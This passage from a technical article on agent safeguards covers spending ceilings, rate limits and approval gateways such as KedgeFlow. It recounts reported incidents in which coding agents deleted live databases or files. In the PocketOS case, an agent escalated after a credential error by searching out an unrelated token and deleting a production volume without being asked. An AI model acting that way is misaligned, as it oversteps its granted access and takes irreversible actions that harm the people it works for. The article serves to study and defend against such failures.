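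A breaker works well when the fault lies with the service. In the accounting case, the fault seems to have been in one record, and a breaker on the formatting tool would have refused valid records too. It also would not have stopped the model from looking for other ways to correct the bad one. Message-queue systems have long handled this problem by counting the attempts for each message. After a few failures, the system moves the message to a separate list, called a dead-letter queue, and continues with the rest. A harness could do the same for ledger records and leave the list for an accountant.

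### A spending ceiling that doesn't wait for the bill

A spending ceiling halts a run when its cost reaches a set amount. Churchill argues that the check belongs before each paid action, because an alert about $50,000 of spending is of little use once the hour is over. The harness can make the check like this:

```
before each paid call:
    worst = the most this call could cost
    if spent + reserved + worst > ceiling: halt the run and alert a person
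    reserved = reserved + worst
after the call:
    reserved = reserved - worst
    spent = spent + actual cost
```

The harness can calculate the maximum cost of a model call from the prompt length, the maximum reply length and the provider's prices. Reserving that amount before the call prevents parallel calls from overrunning the budget. Without a reservation, 50 calls at $3.33 each could all pass the check when only a few dollars remained, and together they would cost about $167. As with idempotency keys, checking and reserving must be a single atomic step. If a call times out, the harness should keep the money reserved, because the provider may have done the work and charged for it.

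Cloud billing systems are usually too slow to stop runaway spending. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026) points out that AWS logs a request to start a server or run a model within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. AWS's automatic budget actions depend on that data refreshing, so a burst of calls can continue for hours after spending passes the budget. The accounting agent was spending about $833 a minute. A ceiling based on a log five minutes behind would have let it spend roughly another $4,200, and one based on the next day's bill would not have saved anything.

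Some budget settings only send an alert and leave the job running. In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a post on Google's AI developer forum, a student describes setting a £5 budget alert before training a language model for about four hours on Google Cloud. The bill was £11,550. No agent was involved, but anyone who relies on the same setting to contain an agent could make the same mistake.

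A ceiling also has to cover every kind of spending. Many teams send their model calls through a relay service that can enforce a budget. Kelly, writing for the vendor Waxell, describes a case where this would not have helped, because the agent used tool calls to set up cloud servers and AWS billed for them. Rented servers also keep costing money after the harness halts the agent, so the harness needs to limit what the agent can commit to, for instance by capping the number of servers and giving each one an automatic shutdown time.

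### The same hour with a limit in place

The table estimates what each control would have allowed the accounting agent in its first hour. It assumes that each attempt was one turn and one call at the average price of $3.33, and that the control covered every call.

| Control | Paid calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15,000 | $50,000 |
| Token bucket with 20 tokens, refilled at 30 a minute | 1,820 | $6,067 |
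| Spending ceiling of $500 | 150 | $500 |
| Backoff with full jitter, up to one minute | About 125 | About $420 |
| Turn limit of 50 | 50 | $167 |
| Record set aside after three attempts | 3 | $10 |

The ceiling would have halted the run after about 36 seconds at the agent's average rate. It doesn't give the lowest cost, but it depends least on the assumptions. Backoff requires the harness to identify each correction as a retry, and setting the record aside requires it to match different calls to the same record. The turn limit would have allowed far more than 50 calls if the agent was making them in parallel, as its speed suggests.

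The $500 ceiling would have limited the company's loss to $500 even if the calls had not all cost $3.33. If the prompt grew with every attempt, the early calls would have cost less than that and the later ones more. If the price rose in proportion to the number of calls already made, the agent would have reached the ceiling after about 1,500 calls, or six minutes.

The token bucket looks weakest because it delays calls but never ends the run, so it saves money only if someone notices the problem in the meantime. If left alone for eight hours overnight, the agent would have made up to 14,420 calls and cost about $48,000, nearly as much as it did without a limit.

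A harness can instead halt the run when the bucket is empty, which is closer to what Churchill recommends. At four calls a second, the accounting agent would have emptied this bucket in about five seconds, after 23 calls. An agent working correctly would also empty it if it had to read 100 records quickly, so a team would have to base the capacity on its agents' normal bursts of calls.

### When a limit fails or causes trouble of its own

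These limits apply equally to useful and useless calls. A month-end reconciliation might legitimately cost $600, and a $500 ceiling would halt it before it finished. If the team then raises the ceiling to $5,000, a runaway agent can spend that much on any day. A separate limit for each type of job, based on what past runs cost, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

A measure of progress would be more precise. The harness could count how many ledger records have passed an independent check and halt the run if the last 20 calls have not added to the total. It shouldn't ask the agent whether it is making progress, since an agent stuck in a loop may believe that the next correction will work. But some work has no such measure. An agent looking for a software fault may read files for an hour without measurable progress and then find the cause.

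A halt can also leave work half finished. If the ceiling stops the agent after it enters a debit but before it enters the matching credit, the ledger won't balance. The harness should halt between complete operations where it can, and record what was in progress for whoever takes over.

A rate-limit refusal can trigger more attempts, because the client library, the wrapper and the runtime above it may each retry. Some services count refused requests towards the limit, so retries can prolong the block. When the error reaches the model, the harness has to make another paid model call to get the agent's next action. If the accounting agent was spending its money on model calls, a rate limit on its database tool might have saved very little. The harness should therefore end the run when spending reaches a set ceiling. If it only returned an error message, the model would try to work around the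 limit.

Limits on individual agents can fail when many agents share a service. Suppose a payment service accepts 100 requests a second, and a company runs 200 agents, each limited to one request a second. Every agent can stay within its limit while the group sends twice what the service accepts. Budgets add up in the same way, so 200 agents with $500 ceilings can together spend $100,000. A company therefore also needs a shared limit, which it can enforce at a gateway that all the agents use.

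When agents share a single limit, one runaway agent can use up everyone's allowance. An article on DZone, a site for software developers, describes a company's agent that called an outside service so often that the service's rate limits disabled the company's integration layer, the software that connects its systems to others. Checkout was down for 90 minutes on a Friday afternoon. This is one author's anecdote, with few details, but the mechanism is common. The rate limits protected the outside service, but the company had no safeguard to keep its own agent from disrupting checkout. A small limit for each agent within the larger shared limit would have left room for customers' orders.

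A limit on calls or spending also does little to reduce the harm that each call can do. With the $500 ceiling, the accounting agent would still have had about 36 seconds of write access to live billing databases, and any of its first 150 calls might have changed a record. Churchill would remove that access and let the agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check would then apply. This protects the ledger from the first bad correction, which a rate limit cannot stop.

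## When does an agent answer an error by destroying something?

An agent can do more damage with one call than the accounting agent did with thousands. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a credential problem and escalated by deleting the company's live database in nine seconds.

In other widely reported deletions, the agent had met no error but treated what it was deleting as disposable. An instruction to stop and ask after an error might prevent an escalation, but it won't prevent these deletions because there is no error to trigger it.

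### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The company's founder, Jer Crane, posted an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. In Crane's account, the deletion happened like this:

1. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a practice copy of the live system.
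2. It met a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the disk on which Railway stores a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It needed a Railway API token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway one `volumeDelete` request with the volume's ID. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

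The volume held the live database. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. The explanation is weak evidence of what led to the call, because the model wrote it afterward, but it is consistent with the request, which contained an ID and nothing to limit the deletion to staging. The case therefore looks like an escalation that also affected the wrong target.

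Crane argues that the agent broke its own safety rules. One rule, as the agent quoted it, bans destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them, but deleting a Railway volume is not a Git command. Like the list of prohibitions that failed to prevent the false police tip, this rule covered some dangerous actions but not the one the agent took. Another rule, never to guess, was broad enough to apply, but it didn't stop the agent.

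### Where the backups went

PocketOS lost its backups along with the volume. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

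Railway recovered all the data, according to an April 27 message from Crane reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database* (2026) reports that both companies confirm this. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, even those who haven't set up backups, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy the recovered data came from.

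Some later accounts confuse the companies involved. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an AWS key, but the command it ran, which Crane and Abdelwahab both print, is a request to Railway's API with a Railway token. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes Anthropic as the operator of Cursor, though Anthropic only supplied the model.

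The founder and the provider disagree about whether that token could have had less power. Crane writes that Railway offers no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token has full power. Abdelwahab lists three types of token, which cover an account, a workspace or a project, and says a project token can cover a single environment. PocketOS's token had account scope, the broadest. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Narrower tokens existed, but none of the three types can be restricted to one kind of operation, such as changing domains. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that a user connects through a login screen.

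### Deletions with no error before them

In July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied the live database of a developer's personal website. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports this from the developer's Reddit post. The developer was redesigning some pages and had connected the agent directly to the database, hosted on Supabase. The agent could run commands and fix problems in the database's structure and contents.

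The agent used Prisma, a tool that records each change to a database's structure in a file called a migration. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of the structure. To do this, Prisma may need a scratch copy called a shadow database, which it empties and rebuilds by replaying the migrations. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma reset all 22 tables. The migration files were out of date and had no record of two of the tables, so those two disappeared completely.

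The agent noticed its mistake within minutes, stopped, and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Most of the content was recovered from backups and data left elsewhere, but the developer had to rebuild parts of the site. Antipov reports no failure before the command, so the agent acted on the wrong target rather than reacting to an error.

The September case involved files on a developer's own computer. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published on September 25, reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. Every account goes back to one Reddit post, which has since been deleted. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the most detail. The developer had asked Claude Code to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten repair tasks went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a test environment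 that contained 614 Windows junctions. A junction looks like a folder but points to another location, and these pointed to the live files.

During the cleanup, Claude Code treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted what it found inside. It removed about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted, so this was also a case of a mistaken target. The French site Developpez.com adds, in *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, that the agent had written the cleanup script itself. None of the accounts mentions a failed attempt before the cleanup, but they are too brief to rule one out.

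Four more reports help show how often the two causes mix:

- In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent described itself as panicking after its queries returned nothing.
- The engineer Alexey Grigorev asked Claude Code to clean up duplicates, and a setup mistake on a new laptop led it to erase the live site and its database instead, according to Fortune (2026). Support staff at AWS helped restore the data.
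- In August 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 tried to undo an error it had made during a backup. As Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports, it wiped the user's home directory, which it had taken for a temporary copy.
- A Railway customer asked the company's built-in agent to look into a connection error. johanstivenrengifo, in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, complains that it deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty one. The customer later marked the thread as solved without saying whether the data came back.

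| Case | What happened just before | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A credential mismatch | Escalation, probably with a mistaken target |
| Supabase database | No failure reported | Mistaken target |
| 48,218 files | No failure reported | Mistaken target |
| Replit | Empty query results | Open, since the only evidence of a motive is the agent's own explanation |
| Grigorev's site | A setup mistake by the user | Mistaken target |
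| Home directory | An error by the agent | Escalation with a mistaken target |
| Railway's built-in agent | A connection error | Escalation, if the customer's account is right |

None of the seven cases was a repeat of an action that had already worked. People chose to post about these cases, so the table can't show which type is more common.

### One valid request

Most of the controls described so far would have let the PocketOS deletion through. An egress filter checks the destination, and an agent that works on a Railway project probably needs Railway on its allowlist. Checking the HTTP method wouldn't have helped, because Railway's API uses GraphQL, where only the request body identifies a deletion. The filter would have needed a rule that matched `volumeDelete` in the body.

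An idempotency key would not have stopped this request, because it blocks only repeats and this was the first copy. A rate limit would not have stopped it either, because it allows at least one call. A spending ceiling would not have been triggered, since the harness had no bill to count. Even a proxy that keeps the real token outside the sandbox would have attached it to this request, as it would to any other request for Railway.

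The file deletion never crossed the network, so no egress filter could have detected it. The number of tool calls is also a poor measure of damage, because a single call that runs a script can delete tens of thousands of files. In the Supabase case, the developer had deliberately given the agent access to the live database.

In each of these deletions, the agent had the power to do something its task didn't require. The checks that help either remove some of that power or make its use reversible.

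### Credentials that fit the job

A token that could only change domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, whatever the agent believed about the volume, and so would a token limited to the staging environment. But Crane's token was for managing domains for the company's services, presumably including live ones, and a token with access to the live environment could still have deleted the volume there. A company that can limit tokens by environment but not by operation therefore has to keep tokens with live access away from its agents.

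For databases, Antipov recommends read-only access by default and a separate database for tests. Read-only access alone would not have worked for the Opus 5 agent, because its task was to fix the database's structure and contents. If it could have written only to a test database, it could have made the same mistake without destroying anything important.

Files need the same kind of limit. The developer in the September case had told Claude Code not to alter the originals, but the script ran with the developer's permissions. If the live folder had been read-only for the agent, the operating system would have blocked any deletion in it, even through a junction.

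### Deletions that wait

With delayed deletion, a service hides the data at once but erases it only after a set period. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API, which the agent used, erased volumes immediately. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to all deletions through the API and now delays the deletion of backups too.

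The 48-hour delay helps even if nobody recognises a bad request when it arrives, as long as someone notices the problem before the delay ends. PocketOS's customers would have noticed within a day, but 48 hours may be too short for an archive that people open once a month.

A delay on deleting volumes also wouldn't have saved the Supabase tables. Prisma emptied them with ordinary database commands and left the database in place, so the host had no volume deletion to postpone. For the same reason, the delay wouldn't protect good records from an agent that overwrites them with bad ones.

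### Backups the agent cannot reach

Backups protect the data in these cases, as long as the same action can't destroy them. Railway's *Backups* describes daily, weekly and monthly schedules, with copies kept for 6, 27 and 89 days respectively. These schedules protect well against a mistake discovered weeks later, but they didn't help Crane on the day the volume was deleted, because the backups were deleted with it.

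The developer who lost 48,218 files had a similar problem with Git, which tracks versions of files. Git keeps old versions in a hidden folder on the same disk. The script deleted the stored contents but left the index, so Git could still list thousands of files but could not restore them. Reddit users pointed out that a copy on a remote service such as GitHub would have survived. This assumes the agent couldn't delete or overwrite that copy with credentials stored on the same machine.

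A useful test for a backup is to list the credentials that can delete it and check whether the agent could find any of them. A backup also restores only the data that existed when it was made. PocketOS got its customers working again from a three-month-old copy, but reservations and new accounts from the three months since were missing until Railway recovered the data.

### What a person should approve

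Asking a person first would have prevented most of the seven cases, if the person had understood the question. Railway stages changes made through its dashboard or its own agent, so the user sees a list of them and none takes effect until the user deploys them. In May 2026 a customer complained, in danniel-porto's *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, that Railway's agent had responded to a database crash by replacing the volume. Railway replied automatically that both changes in the customer's screenshots were marked "Discarded", so they had never taken effect. The agent had proposed the same sort of escalation as in the PocketOS case, but staging prevented it from being carried out.

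A person can also approve the wrong thing. The request that deleted PocketOS's database identified the volume only by a long string of letters and digits that few people would recognise, and `prisma migrate diff` looks like a harmless comparison. The approval prompt should describe the effect and the target in ordinary words, for example "delete the disk of the live customer database, last written to a minute ago". Crane also wants confirmation to require a step the agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message.

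An approval has to apply only to the exact action the person approved. If a person approves deleting a staging volume but the system records only that the agent may delete a volume, the agent could send the live volume's ID and the approval would cover that too. The system should store the target and every parameter with the approval, and refuse any request that differs.

### A condition on the target

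Even an exact approval can go out of date. A volume that was unused at noon may hold a live database at two o'clock. The agent can guard against this by sending a condition with the request, such as "delete this volume only if no service is using it" or "only if its record is still at version 12". The service refuses the request if the condition is false.

This would have protected PocketOS if the API had required it, since the live database was in use. Prisma could similarly refuse a shadow database that already holds data unless the user has marked it as disposable. A cleanup script can look up each file's real location and skip any file outside the test folder.

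The timing of the condition check matters, and *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) distinguishes three levels. At the strongest, the target checks the condition and makes the change in one atomic step. At the middle level, the check happens just before the request is sent, so the target can still change before the request takes effect. At the weakest, the system checks only the result, after the target has accepted the request, which is too late for an irreversible deletion.

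### How KedgeFlow uses up a permission

KedgeFlow is a design for a gateway that combines exact approval, credentials the agent never holds and a condition on the target. He and Yu built it mainly for the case in which an attacker controls the agent, but it treats an honest mistake in the same way. Their example is an agent that wants to drain a server, which means taking it out of active service. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

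1. The agent proposes the action, including the server's name and the version of its record that the agent expects.
2. A controller outside the agent compares the proposal with the company's policy and with evidence such as a human review. If the agent reports that someone has approved the action, that doesn't count as evidence.
3. The controller issues a grant, a signed permission for this action on this server with these parameters. The grant is linked to an allowance that works only once, which the system records in a shared store.
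4. The agent sends its request and the grant to the gateway. If the two differ, the gateway refuses and the allowance remains unused.
5. If they match, the gateway marks the allowance as used.
6. The gateway obtains its own credential for the target, confirms that the policy still permits the action, and sends the request.
7. The target makes the change only if its record is still at the expected version.

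He and Yu prove that at most one attempt can claim an allowance, because a claim succeeds only if the allowance is unused and marks it as used in the same atomic step. If the controller replaces an unused grant, such as one about to expire, the new grant shares the old allowance. The proof assumes that a used allowance never becomes unused again. Restoring the shared store from a backup made before the claim would break this assumption.

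The design blocks a repeated call after a lost acknowledgement, even if the agent gives the call a new identifier. In one test, the target made the change and then returned a 503 error. The gateway recorded the outcome as unknown and left the allowance used. When the agent called again with a new request identifier, the gateway refused, so the target received only one request and made one change. Idempotency keys don't give this protection, because an agent that generates a new key can repeat a destructive change.

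This safety has a price when the first request never ran:

| What happened to the first request | Retry with a key that the service honours | Retry with a used allowance |
|---|---|---|
| It never ran | The service carries it out | The gateway refuses, and the work remains undone |
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | The service returns the original reply | The gateway refuses, and the outcome remains unknown |
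| It is still in progress | It takes effect once | The gateway refuses, and the first request may still take effect |

KedgeFlow therefore gives an at-most-once guarantee for permissions, whereas a key can give exactly-once effects. The at-most-once guarantee seems better for deleting a database, because a deletion that fails to happen does very little harm. It is less attractive for a refund, since the customer would have to wait while somebody investigated.

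To settle an unknown outcome, the system queries the target without resending the action or restoring the allowance. It accepts that the change happened only if the answer identifies the change at the target and matches the original attempt, allowance and grant. In tests with scripted answers, it rejected four with a wrong detail, left a pending one as unknown and accepted the one that matched. The controller can issue a new allowance only with reliable evidence that the first request had no effect and protection against a late commit. RetryBench sets much the same standard for a justified retry.

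Some duplicates can still get through. If the controller issues two separate grants for the same drain, the gateway cannot recognise them as one job. The network could also deliver the gateway's request to the target twice. To catch this, KedgeFlow sends a sequence number with each request, and the target has to refuse requests with old numbers. The target in the tests did this, but many real services might not.

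### What the tests covered

All 58 of He and Yu's tests passed. The main results were these:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 6,560 simultaneous attempts to claim 82 allowances | 82 claims and 6,478 refusals |
| 32 simultaneous calls with one grant | One change and 31 refusals |
| A different server or different parameters after approval | Refusal, with the allowance unused |
| A forged approval in a tool's reply | No grant |
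| A second call after a lost reply | Refusal, with one change in total |
| Three direct requests to the target, around the gateway | Refusal |
| A harmful drain under a deliberately loose policy | The target carried it out |

In the last test, the gateway worked correctly, but the policy allowed a harmful action, so the controller issued a valid grant for it. If somebody at PocketOS had approved the deletion believing that the volume belonged to staging, KedgeFlow would have deleted that exact volume unless the condition on the target had caught the mistake.

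In the tests, a script played the agent instead of a language model, the target was a mock, and everything ran on one workstation. The results are good evidence that the code follows the design, but they don't show how the gateway would perform with a real cloud service or how much work it would block by mistake. He and Yu also identify, but did not test, five points where a crash would leave an attempt half finished, such as after the gateway claims the allowance but before it sends anything. If the shared store is down, nobody can make a protected change, which could cause harm in an emergency.

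The gateway also does not coordinate separate permissions. Suppose a service runs on three servers and needs two. One agent has approval to drain the first server, and another to drain the second. Both approvals were reasonable when the controller gave them, and both requests match their grants, but carrying out both leaves only one server running. He and Yu leave this problem to a future version in which agents would reserve shared capacity before acting.

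All of this also requires the gateway to be the only way to reach the target. He and Yu warn that a company has to find and restrict every other route, including direct API access, credentials in the command line and tokens that programs inherit. The token at PocketOS was one of these routes. An agent behind a gateway could still have found it in the unrelated file and sent the deletion straight to Railway. A list of known risks might have omitted the token, because Crane thought it could only change domains.
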